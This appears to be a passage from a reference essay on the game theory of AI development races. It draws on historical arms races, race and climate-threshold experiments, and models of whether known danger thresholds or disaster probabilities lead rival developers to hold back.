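Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example for each combination of public or private information and a narrow or wide gap between competitors. Sputnik illustrates a close race with public information. The missile race illustrates private information, with the United States believing it was far behind. South Africa's nuclear programme is their example of a close race with private information, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is their example of a wide gap with public information.

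The end of the missile race fits the model badly. Once the United States learned in 1961 that it was far ahead, the race should have resembled the model's case of public information with a wide gap, in which the leader can relax. But by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the earlier build-up as evidence of risk-taking, so it is hard to defend the model by saying that it is about precautions and not the size of arsenals.

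South Africa pursued nuclear weapons from 1971 until it dismantled them in 1990 and 1991, and it put secrecy ahead of speed. It completed its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that, because nobody knew how far South Africa had got, rivals did not start their own programmes and the international response stayed moderate. But the superpowers had had nuclear weapons for decades, so the gap between them and South Africa was not small. It's also unclear who was competing with South Africa to be first, so the case may not show that secrecy calms a race.

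As for the treaty, the stockpiles of most nuclear powers are public knowledge, and countries that could build a bomb but are far behind, such as Argentina and Brazil, do not try to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues put this down partly to the visible gap. But the treaty also gives such countries access to civilian nuclear technology, and a weapons programme could bring international retaliation, so either could explain their restraint. North Korea, which is weak but very hostile, did start building weapons, which does fit the role of enmity in the model.

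The atomic bomb is their example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the critical mass, the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb, ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Scientists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed so much that the American government could forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944. The project went ahead with the first test in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. (Calculations had made this look improbable, but the worry lasted until the test.)

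In those years, scientists grew surer that a bomb was possible, and over the same period the United States entered the war. The scientists had mostly learned that a bomb was feasible, which need not make a small lead any more decisive. Entering the war raised enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, so fear of a rival cannot be the only explanation.

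Like Sputnik and the missile race, the other cases illustrate the model but do not test it. To test it, researchers would have to choose races without knowing how they turned out and measure how much safety each side gave up.

### Playing the race in a laboratory

Risk-taking is easier to measure in an experiment such as the AI race game, for which Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online. In each round, choosing Unsafe moved a player half a step further than choosing Safe and also paid more. Unsafe paid 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe paid 1 and 0.6. The player who had taken more steps when the race ended won another 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The risk of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, and a winner who had a setback lost everything they had earned in the game.

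Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90. The lack of any difference between 60 and 90 is less strange than it looks. Here are the average payoffs for players who pick one option and stick to it:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both always Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
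| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At both 60 and 90 percent, the best reply to Safe is Safe and the best reply to Unsafe is Unsafe, so both versions are coordination games. At 10 percent, Unsafe is the best reply to both. These best replies are only part of the explanation, because players could also copy each other's moves, which makes starting with Safe more attractive at 90 percent.

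The difference between the 10 percent group and the other two groups is weaker evidence than it seems. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. About 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. When the analysis controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics, the effect of the maximum risk was no longer statistically significant.

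The opponent's previous choice mattered far more. In the simpler analyses, an opponent's Unsafe choice more than doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round. Players' general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour.

The paper's title overstates the evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. But for a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a bigger lead was associated with slightly higher odds of choosing Unsafe again. In the analysis that ignored such differences, players who were ahead were, if anything, a little more likely to choose Unsafe. This is partly because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, and winners did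 choose it more often than losers.

The experiment covers only races in which luck matters little. A lead of half a step was enough to win the whole prize, so luck had almost no role beyond the uncertainty about when the race would end. A direct test of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model would draw the winner by a weighted lottery and hide the positions from some of the pairs.

### How decisive is the AI race?

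There is much better evidence about how close AI developers are to one another than about how reliably the one ahead wins, which is a separate question.

The leading American companies are very close. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems, with a score of 161. ProPakistani reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was one point behind. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further back. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index. At that rate, a one-point lead equals about two weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the open-weight gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

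Other measures give different gaps. In tests of hacking ability, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions. Two models that are nearly level overall can be far apart on a particular task. Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent and GPT-5.5 about 75 percent on the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

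All these figures are for released models. Developers' internal models are often more capable, and outsiders learn about them late, so the real race lies somewhere between the private-information and public-information cases.

Nobody has measured decisiveness, but an invented example can illustrate the crossover at m = 6. Suppose a developer could save six months by dropping every precaution. At m = 6, a developer with a three-month lead, half the full saving, wins 95 percent of the time. Public information would therefore be the riskier condition only if a developer three months ahead almost never lost. This is a rough guide, because the exact crossover depends on µ and enmity.

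If winning means selling the best AI products, decisiveness looks lower than that. Leads are short, different models lead on different tasks, and companies in second place still earn a great deal. The race may not even have a finish line. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can speed up or slow down at any time, each firm earns profits continuously rather than winning a prize, and these profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Higher revenue doesn't seem to secure a long lead either. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, yet the best open-weight model on its hacking index comes from the Chinese developer Z.ai. This comparison is crude, because revenue isn't the same as research spending and followers can learn from leaders' published work.

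If the prize is a lasting strategic advantage, decisiveness could be much higher. A developer whose systems automate AI research might turn a lead of weeks into a lead of years. There are signs of movement toward such automation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. Emery-Xu and colleagues argued in 2023 that openness is safest in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, and they warned against believing hype about rapid progress, since experts then thought transformative AI was decades away. That warning is much weaker now. Anthropic says that it has met its threshold for automated research, and in their own model, secrecy is safer when a race is near its end.

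The danger from a desperate laggard also depends on how hostile it is to the leader. This danger applies less to Anthropic and OpenAI, which are nearly level, than to a developer or state that is months behind, deeply hostile to the leader, and still able to win by deploying something it does not yet understand. A months-long gap between the United States and China might create that situation if relations worsened.

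Developers may also disagree about how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both sides know m, but they point out that a state may cut corners if it thinks its rival believes decisiveness is high, even if it believes decisiveness is low. A company that thinks a three-week lead matters very little could still rush because it expects its competitors to rush to gain one.

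## Does knowing where the danger begins help rivals stop short of it?

In most of the race models so far, a developer chooses how carefully to race but has no point at which to stop. A known danger threshold would give rivals such a point. The theory of when they would stop short of the threshold comes mainly from research on climate treaties. Warming past some point could trigger abrupt changes, such as the loss of the polar ice sheets. These changes would hurt every country, but each saves money by leaving the emission cuts to others.

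### How a known threshold changes the game

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) gives an example with 20 countries. Each unit of emission cuts is worth 1 to every country, whoever makes it, because it slows ordinary, gradual warming. Cutting q units costs a country q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country that thinks only of itself cuts 1 unit. Avoiding catastrophe takes 600 units in total, or 30 per country.

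Suppose all 20 countries have agreed to cut 30 units. A country that drops back to 1 unit saves 449.5 in costs and loses 29 in benefits from slower warming, so it gains 420.5 before counting the catastrophe. But the total is now below 600, so the catastrophe happens, and the country that quit suffers along with everyone else. If the catastrophe costs each country more than 420.5, quitting doesn't pay. In general, the condition is

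X ≥ (c/2)(Q/N − b/c)²,

where X is each country's loss from the catastrophe, Q is the total cut needed to avoid it, N is the number of countries, b is the benefit of a unit of cuts to each country, and c sets how fast costs rise. (In the example, b and c are both 1.)

When the condition holds, the countries are in a coordination game. As Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". Without the threshold, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

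This works only if the catastrophe would cause each country a loss of more than 420.5. If the loss is between 50 and 420.5, the countries would all be better off avoiding the catastrophe together, but each would gain by quitting, so they remain in a prisoner's dilemma. Below 50, avoiding it isn't worthwhile even for the group as a whole. Even above 420.5, there is a second equilibrium in which no country does much, because none can reach 600 alone.

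Barrett argues that a treaty can solve this last problem, and uses an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues to explain how. Six players had €40 each and had to pay in a total of €120 or face a 90 percent chance of losing whatever they had left. Only five of the ten groups succeeded, but the players could not communicate. Suppose they had signed a treaty to pay €20 each and one player had pulled out. The other five could reduce their payments to €84 in total. The player who quit could then do no better than pay the missing €36, which would leave them with €4 instead of the €20 they would have kept by staying in.

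### Why uncertainty brings the dilemma back

If nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, a country that quits makes the catastrophe somewhat more likely instead of certain. To extend Barrett's example, suppose that the catastrophe would cost each of the 20 countries 500, and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 550 and 650 units. Each unit of cuts within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 5 to each country, in addition to the 1 it gains from slower warming.

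A country cutting 30 units would give up about 30 to cut one more and get back 6. All 20 countries together would get back 120, so they would want the unit cut, but no single country wants to make the cut, so each reduces its effort. Since no country would cut more than 6 units for a return of 6 per unit, the total never gets near 550, and the countries end up back at 1 unit each. If they had known the threshold was 600, the same countries could have avoided the catastrophe.

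Narrowing the uncertainty can restore the coordination game, but in this example the range would have to be less than about 17 units wide, or 3 percent of the threshold. Even that depends on the example's assumption that the risk stops abruptly at the top of the range. Barrett finds that when the probability tails off gradually instead, countries have no clear point to coordinate on, whether the tail is thin or fat. Uncertainty about the size of the loss interferes much less with coordination. If countries care only about average outcomes, the expected loss takes the place of X.

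### How narrow does the uncertainty have to be?

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the theory on 400 participants in groups of ten. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided catastrophe, and also knowing the size of the loss made little difference. None of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold avoided catastrophe.

In that experiment, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 poker chips. Two years later, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tried narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Each player could contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group, and if the group fell short of the threshold, each player lost €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group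 target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

The theory predicts a sharp dividing line. After the €0.05 return, an expensive chip costs its owner €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/R. A chip is therefore worth buying if 15/R is at least 0.95, which means that the range can be no wider than 15.8 chips. The results were close to this:

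| Possible threshold, in chips | Average group contribution | Outcome for the ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 151 | 8 avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 154 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and 6 had a 30–80% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117 | None could avoid it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | None could avoid it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77 | 1 had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

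Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 turned partial or full success into complete failure. These results are not a fully independent confirmation of the 2012 experiment, because the first and last rows reuse groups from it. The theory was also less accurate about how much people would give. It predicted that players would give nothing beyond the dividing line, but they gave much more, perhaps because the first ten chips were so cheap.

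Players' pledges gave no sign that their contributions would fall. The average pledge was 14.7 chips per player when the threshold was known and 15.8 when the range was widest, while the average contribution fell from 15.1 to 7.7. If AI developers behaved the same way, their promises to stop would look just as firm when nobody knew where the threshold was, but would be much less reliable.

### Warnings that arrive partway through

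Real warnings tend to come after rivals have made many of their decisions. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, studied this with 240 participants in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. Groups whose total contributions fell short of the threshold lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

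| Information about the threshold | Average total contribution | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $120, known from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The narrower warning, which removed 90 percent of the uncertainty, clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The wider one, which removed 70 percent, had no reliable effect. The chance of avoiding catastrophe rose from 42 to 61 percent with the narrower warning, but this increase was not statistically significant. With only ten groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of that size.

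These numbers don't establish a universal standard of precision. The successful warning placed the threshold within 10 percent of $120, but every group in the 2014 experiment failed with a range of 135 to 165 chips, which is also within 10 percent of its midpoint. The two games had different costs and losses, and players who could watch one another for ten rounds had more opportunity to build trust than players who chose once. Uncertainty was also less destructive in the repeated game, where groups that never received a warning gave $101 on average, compared with the Nash equilibrium of about $11 that Hurlstone and colleagues calculated.

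The groups that received the narrower warning also left little margin of safety. They needed to contribute $132, or $22 per player, to be certain of avoiding catastrophe. Most aimed for about $120, which was $2 less per player and left a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. Only two of the ten groups reached $132.

A warning may also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026), in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested this with 750 participants in groups of five. Some groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. Other groups knew from the start that it was between 100 and 200.

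The warned groups raised their contributions sharply but were not statistically significantly more likely to reach 150 tokens, the middle of the new range. The success rate was 28 percent after the less precise warning and 36 percent after the more precise one, compared with 28 percent for groups that had faced the range of 100 to 200 all along. All the groups given the more precise warning reached the old target of 100 tokens, compared with 80 percent of unwarned groups. The warning may have helped them do so, though the difference was of borderline significance, and 100 tokens was no longer enough to avoid the catastrophe.

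Little time remained, which was part of the problem. Each of the five players could give at most 4 tokens a round, so together they could add only 100 in the last five rounds. A group that had contributed 50 by halfway could reach 150 only if everyone gave the maximum in every remaining round.

Certainty didn't guarantee success either. Every group reached a known threshold of 100 tokens, but only 64 percent reached a known threshold of 150. Players who split the higher target equally would each keep 10 of their 40 tokens, compared with 20 for the lower one, so success was worth less and a single free rider was harder to make up for. Uncertainty also didn't always reduce contributions. Groups facing a threshold somewhere between 50 and 150 gave about as much as groups facing a known threshold of 100, though somewhat fewer of them reached 100.

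### When uncertainty makes people more careful

Uncertainty can also increase effort. In *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (McBride, 2004), each person decides whether to contribute to a project that succeeds only if enough people do. A contribution makes a difference only if it takes the group over the threshold, so a person contributes if the chance of that is at least the cost of contributing divided by the value of success.

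An invented case with five people shows the effect. Contributing costs 1, and the table gives the number of contributors in the best equilibrium:

| Contributors needed | Success worth 10 | Success worth 4 | Success worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3 or 4, equally likely | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 to 5, equally likely | 5 | 0 | 0 |

When success is worth 10, more uncertainty leads more people to contribute, because even the fifth person has a one in five chance of being pivotal, which gives an expected benefit of 2. When success is worth 2, the chance of being pivotal has to be at least one half, so a little uncertainty stops everyone from contributing.

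This contradicts Barrett less than it seems to. The theory behind the 2014 experiment also predicts that groups will give slightly more when the threshold lies somewhere between 145 and 155 than when it is exactly 150, as long as the potential loss is large enough to keep them on the safe side of the dividing line. Both theories imply that how much uncertainty people can tolerate depends on how much they stand to lose.

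McBride tested the prediction on students in groups of five and found only moderate support. The students weighed costs and benefits less exactly than the theory requires, but they were more likely to contribute when they thought doing so might decide the outcome.

People have a different reason for caution when they already know that some level is safe. In *Threatening thresholds?*, Diekert (2017) considers people who share a resource, such as a freshwater reservoir that salt water will permanently ruin if the water level drops too far. They know that their current use is safe. If they use more and nothing happens, they learn that the new level of use is safe too, but not how close they came to disaster.

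In this model, people either stay at the level they know is safe or go beyond it once and then stop. Spreading the same increase over several steps would carry the same total risk and delay the benefit. The more they can already use safely, the smaller the increase, because they have more to lose. If the safe level is high enough, staying there is an equilibrium even though nobody knows where the threshold is. Diekert therefore argues that the sharp contrast between known and unknown thresholds disappears once people make decisions over time.

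In one of Diekert's examples, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the whole resource, and people value each year's benefits at 80 percent of the previous year's. Suppose they know that using 20 percent of the resource is safe. The formulas give these results for the cautious equilibrium:

| Number of users | Share they go on to use | Risk of ruining the resource | Safe share at which they would stay put |
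|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 25% | 38% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 43% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% | 53% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 64% |

With more users, each still gets the whole benefit of taking more but bears a smaller share of the loss, so even the cautious equilibrium becomes reckless. There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone takes as much as possible immediately. Even when the threshold is known, people in this model use up everything immediately if the threshold is so low that they would have to leave most of the resource unused.

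AI developers are in some ways like people who share a reservoir. Their systems have not caused a catastrophe, and earn money that a disaster would put at risk. But much of the benefit in an AI race comes from being ahead, whereas reservoir users gain nothing from using more than their neighbours.

### An uncertain threshold in a race

The following example is this reference's own. It adds a threshold to the kind of race that Emery-Xu and colleagues model. Two equally placed rivals each choose a capability level, and the one with the higher level is more likely to win. The same logistic function as before gives the probability of winning, with decisiveness m. The payoffs are also the same: 1 for winning safely, 1 − e if the rival wins safely, and 0 for a disaster, where e is enmity.

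Neither rival can cut precautions this time. A disaster happens if the higher of their two levels is past the danger threshold. The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width W. Both rivals know where the range begins, so they know that any level below it is safe.

Below the range, going higher improves a rival's odds at no risk, so both climb at least to its lower edge. Suppose both have gone a distance x into the range, and one considers a tiny further step, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε × m/4. Winning instead of losing is worth e, as long as there is no disaster, which has a probability of (W − x)/W. The extra risk is ε/W, and what the rival puts at risk is its average payoff without a disaster, 1 − e/2. The step does not pay if

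(W − x)/W × em/4 ≤ (1 − e/2)/W,

which simplifies to

W − x ≤ (4 − 2e)/(em).

The rivals have a reason to stop only when the part of the range still ahead of them is no wider than the right-hand side, w*. A larger step is even less worthwhile than a small one, because each further increase in capability adds less to the chance of winning. It never helps for one rival to step back alone, because the other's level still determines the risk.

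In the safest equilibrium, then, both climb to the edge of the known safe range and stop there if W is at most w*. If W is larger, they go on until only w* of the range is left, and the risk of disaster is

1 − w*/W.

Here are the risks for some values:

| Enmity e | Decisiveness m | w* | W = 0.2 | W = 0.4 | W = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
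| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 50% | 75% | 90% |

In the first row, if one rival steps 0.01 past the point where danger begins, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 52.5 percent. The wider the range over which the danger is spread, the less risk this step adds. If the range is 1 wide, the step adds a 1 percent risk of disaster, and the rival's payoff rises from 0.50 to about 0.52. If the range is 0.2 wide, the same step adds a 5 percent risk, and the payoff falls slightly below 0.50.

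The rivals gain nothing as a pair by entering the range, because one of them wins either way and going further together only adds risk. When W is larger than w*, they therefore face the kind of dilemma Barrett describes, in which each would prefer that both stop at the safe edge but has a reason to go further.

The scale of capability is arbitrary, but at full enmity a rival with a lead of w* wins 88 percent of the time, whatever the scale. So the rivals can stop safely only if the uncertainty about the threshold is no wider than a lead that would make one of them a strong favourite. When small leads are decisive, researchers have to locate the threshold very precisely.

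In this example, better shared knowledge of the threshold's location never increases the average risk. If W is 1 in the first row and researchers find out which half of the range contains the threshold, the risk falls from 80 to 60 percent, whichever half it is. Learning about rivals' capabilities, by contrast, can make a race more dangerous. But partial knowledge of the threshold still leaves a lot of risk, and these figures are for the safest equilibrium. In other equilibria the rivals go further, and in one of them both go past the whole range because each expects the other to.

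The zero in the table also depends on there being a point below which every level is completely safe. If beliefs about the threshold followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation as the range of width 0.2, no level would be completely safe, and the risk in the first row would be about 16 percent.

### Stopping at the edge leaves no margin

When the rivals do stop safely, they stop at the edge of the safe range. As long as one stays there, the other would reduce its chance of winning by holding back further, without making anyone safer. If they underestimate their own capability, they will therefore pass the edge without knowing it. Suppose W is 0.2 and both rivals are 0.05 further along than their tests suggest. They think the risk of disaster is zero, but it is 25 percent. The same error would produce a 50 percent risk if W were 0.1, and would make disaster certain if they knew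 the threshold exactly.

Knowing the threshold more precisely can be dangerous for rivals that overestimate how precisely they know their own position. If both know that their tests may share an error, that possible error acts like extra uncertainty about the threshold. They will then keep a full safety margin only if the combined uncertainty is no wider than w*. If it is wider, competition pushes them into the margin. Capability evaluations do have errors of this kind, so rivals would probably have to agree on a margin, since neither has a reason to keep one alone.

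### Climate games and private prizes

In the experiments most like an AI race, people take from a shared resource instead of paying to protect something. Their results are mixed. In a review of earlier studies, Barrett and Dannenberg report that people who are less sure how much of a resource there is tend to ask for more, and expect others to ask for more too. The effect was significant only when the uncertainty increased greatly. Diekert cites an experiment in which participants failed to coordinate on a cautious way of dividing an uncertain amount, but it was unclear whether they could communicate.

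In *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024) had 360 participants share a resource in groups of four. Groups that were told a range for the threshold did not cooperate noticeably more than groups that were told only that a threshold existed. This fits the climate experiments, in which vague improvements in knowledge often made no difference. It does not show that merely announcing a danger is useless, because both sets of groups knew there was one.

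Even these climate games have no prize for being first. A player who holds back a €1 chip saves the same amount whatever the others have done. In a race, the value of another step comes from overtaking the rival, so that value depends on enmity and decisiveness, which the experiments don't vary. The results therefore support the general claim that narrow uncertainty helps, but they don't show how narrow the uncertainty would have to be for AI developers.

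Climate cooperation also differs from an AI race because emission cuts add up, so countries can make up for one that does too little. They can also threaten to leave more of the cuts to that country, and Barrett's treaty works partly because the remaining members can do this to a country that quits. In a race with a danger threshold, a single developer that crosses it can cause the disaster however much the others hold back, so AI developers would need some other penalty.

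Timing is less of a problem in an AI race than in the 2026 experiment, where groups received a warning and then ran out of rounds in which to contribute. A developer that learns it is close to a threshold only has to stop, which it can do at once if it hasn't already crossed it.

The leader may still lose more than anyone else by stopping. The climate experiments gave all players the same resources, but in a real race one developer reaches the threshold first, and its rivals can catch up if it waits there. With decisiveness of 10, a leader that is 0.2 ahead would win 88 percent of the time, but only 50 percent if it stops at the threshold and its rival catches up. The leader therefore has a reason to argue that the threshold is higher than others think.

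Disagreement about the threshold makes the race riskier even if both sides are sincere. Suppose that e is 1 and m is 10, and that each rival is willing to stop at the edge of what it considers safe. Both think the uncertain range is 0.2 wide, but the pessimist thinks it starts at 0 and the optimist thinks it starts at 0.1. The optimist climbs to 0.1. The pessimist thinks this already carries a 50 percent risk of disaster, but it does best to follow, because staying behind would lower its chance of winning without reducing the risk its rival has already taken.

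## Does knowing how likely or how bad disaster is restrain racers?

Rivals who know where the danger threshold lies would sometimes slow down if they also learned how dangerous it would be to cross, since nobody wants to win a race that ends in disaster. But the effect of this news depends heavily on what they believed before.

The following example is this reference's own. Two equally matched rivals have reached a known danger threshold, and each decides whether to hold there or cross it. If either crosses, a disaster hits both of them with probability q, and it makes no difference to q whether one crosses or both do. As before, a safe win pays 1, a safe loss 1 − e and a disaster 0, where e is enmity. A rival that crosses alone wins. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Rival A's payoffs are:

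| | B holds | B crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 1 − e/2 | (1 − q)(1 − e) |
| **A crosses** | 1 − q | (1 − q)(1 − e/2) |

If B holds, A does best to hold as long as 1 − e/2 is at least 1 − q, or equivalently, q is at least e/2. If B crosses, A does best to cross too, however dangerous that is, because A faces the danger either way and crossing gives it a chance of winning. The rivals are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when q is below e/2 and in a coordination game when q is above it.

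Assume for now that the rivals hold whenever that is an equilibrium, and that enmity is 1, so they hold if q is at least 0.5. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. Rivals who don't know which will act on the average, 0.6, and hold, so the risk of disaster is zero and each side's payoff is 0.5. If a study then reveals the true figure, they still hold if it is 0.9, but both cross if it is 0.3. On average, the study raises the risk of disaster from 0 to 15 percent and cuts each side's payoff from 0.5 to 0.425.

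With other starting beliefs, a study helps a lot. If q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, its average is 0.4 and uninformed rivals cross. Once they know the true value, they cross only if it is 0.1, so the risk of disaster falls from 40 to 5 percent and the payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.475.

| Possible values of q | Uninformed rivals | Risk before the study | Average risk after it | Payoff before | Average payoff after |
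|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or 0.9 | Hold | 0% | 15% | 0.5 | 0.425 |
| 0.1 or 0.7 | Cross | 40% | 5% | 0.3 | 0.475 |
| 0.6 or 0.9 | Hold | 0% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 or 0.4 | Cross | 25% | 25% | 0.375 | 0.375 |

A developer with no rivals could never expect to lose by learning q, since it could always carry on as before. Rivals can lose if fear of disaster was all that kept them from crossing. At q = 0.3, they would still do better if both held (0.5 each) than if both crossed (0.35 each), but either could now get 0.7 by crossing alone. So a reassuring result can intensify a race even when it is true and everyone understands it, while a frightening result changes nothing if the racers were already frightened enough to hold.

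The example leaves out any benefits the rivals might share from crossing the threshold. If systems beyond it would cure diseases, reassuring news could be worth some extra risk. The calculations showing that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere were also reassuring, and they correctly removed a reason to stop.

The assumption that the rivals hold whenever they can was generous, because each may think there is some chance that the other will cross. At full enmity, holding is the better choice only if that chance is no more than 2 − 1/q. The limit is 18 percent when q is 0.55, 33 percent when it is 0.6 and 89 percent when it is 0.9. Greater danger therefore makes restraint possible and also helps it withstand more doubt about the other side.

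Distrust can reverse the first result. If each rival thinks the other is 50 percent likely to cross, uninformed rivals facing an average q of 0.6 both cross. The same study that endangered trusting rivals then reduces the risk from 60 to 15 percent, because even wary rivals hold if it finds that q is 0.9.

### How bad as well as how likely

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out how the severity of a disaster trades off against its probability. Two sides can each pause or build superintelligence. If both pause, nothing changes. A side that builds alone gains W if its system works and loses D if it doesn't, so building pays only if (1 − q)W is more than qD. The game switches from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when q reaches

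1/(1 + D/W).

If disaster is as bad as winning is good, q has to reach 50 percent. If disaster is 9 times as bad, 10 percent is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. The switching point doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a side that expects its rival to pause is in no danger of losing.

The essay's author considers 9 a conservative ratio, given that disaster could mean extinction. A commenter objects that decision-makers might disagree because superintelligence could let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age, which makes W very large for them. The author replies that government decision-makers probably don't consider life extension, although heads of AI companies might.

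The example above sets e = 1, which treats defeat as no better than disaster. This is convenient but probably wrong. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, and that allowing for this can make defection more tempting when disaster is unlikely. In the hold-or-cross example, however, lower enmity seems to make defection less tempting. At e = 0.5, q needs to be only 0.25 for restraint to be an equilibrium.

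The two results differ because holding can mean two things. In the example, rivals who hold keep competing safely and one of them wins, so a milder defeat makes both holding and racing more attractive. But holding might instead mean a pause that keeps things as they are, which could be worth 0.5 to each side. A milder defeat then makes only racing more attractive. With q = 0.1 and e = 0.5, racing together would be worth 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, to each side, so both would prefer it to a pause.

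### When danger turns the race into a coordination game

Abraham and colleagues find a version of the switch with simpler payoffs. The country that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss c. A country that accelerates against a rival at the baseline pace raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − x, where x is the slower country's chance. This gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if it is more than c and in a coordination game if it is less.

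Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter. The extra chance of winning is worth 2, so an expected loss of 3 is enough to make joint restraint stable. The result is the same whether that expected loss comes from a 10 percent chance of losing 30 or a 1 percent chance of losing 300.

The same news can raise both sides of this comparison, though. An evaluation showing that a model could do a great deal of harm usually also shows that it is very capable, and capability makes winning valuable. If a result raises c from 3 to 3.5 but doubles the gap between A and B, a country that accelerates gains 4 and loses 3.5, and the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues treat c and the prize as independent and list a link between them as future work. Because much of the evidence that AI is dangerous also shows that it is powerful, I think this is one of the more serious gaps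 in the argument that fear will restrain racers.

Fear of disaster also restrains countries less when AGI is far away. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn something from ordinary AI progress until it does. Suppose, as above, that accelerating leaves a country 1 worse off once AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 50 percent a round, a country that commits to one pace prefers restraint as long as accelerating earns it less than 1 extra in each round before then. If the chance is 10 percent, it prefers restraint only when the extra earnings are below about 0.11 a round. Better knowledge of the disaster would therefore do more to restrain countries that thought AGI was close.

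Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also reports that adding accumulating existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

### Four kinds of race

Roussel and colleagues allow one state to be ahead of the other. In their model a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a disaster is worth −C. Here W is the winner's advantage, which plays the part of enmity. The 15 percent risk of disaster from sprinting applies only if the state that sprints wins. The model has four kinds of outcome, which they call worlds:

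- In **Preemption**, both states race. This happens when they are close together and C is low.
- In **Trust**, the two states are in a coordination game.
- In **Safe Harmony**, C is so high that both pause.
- In **Subversion**, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

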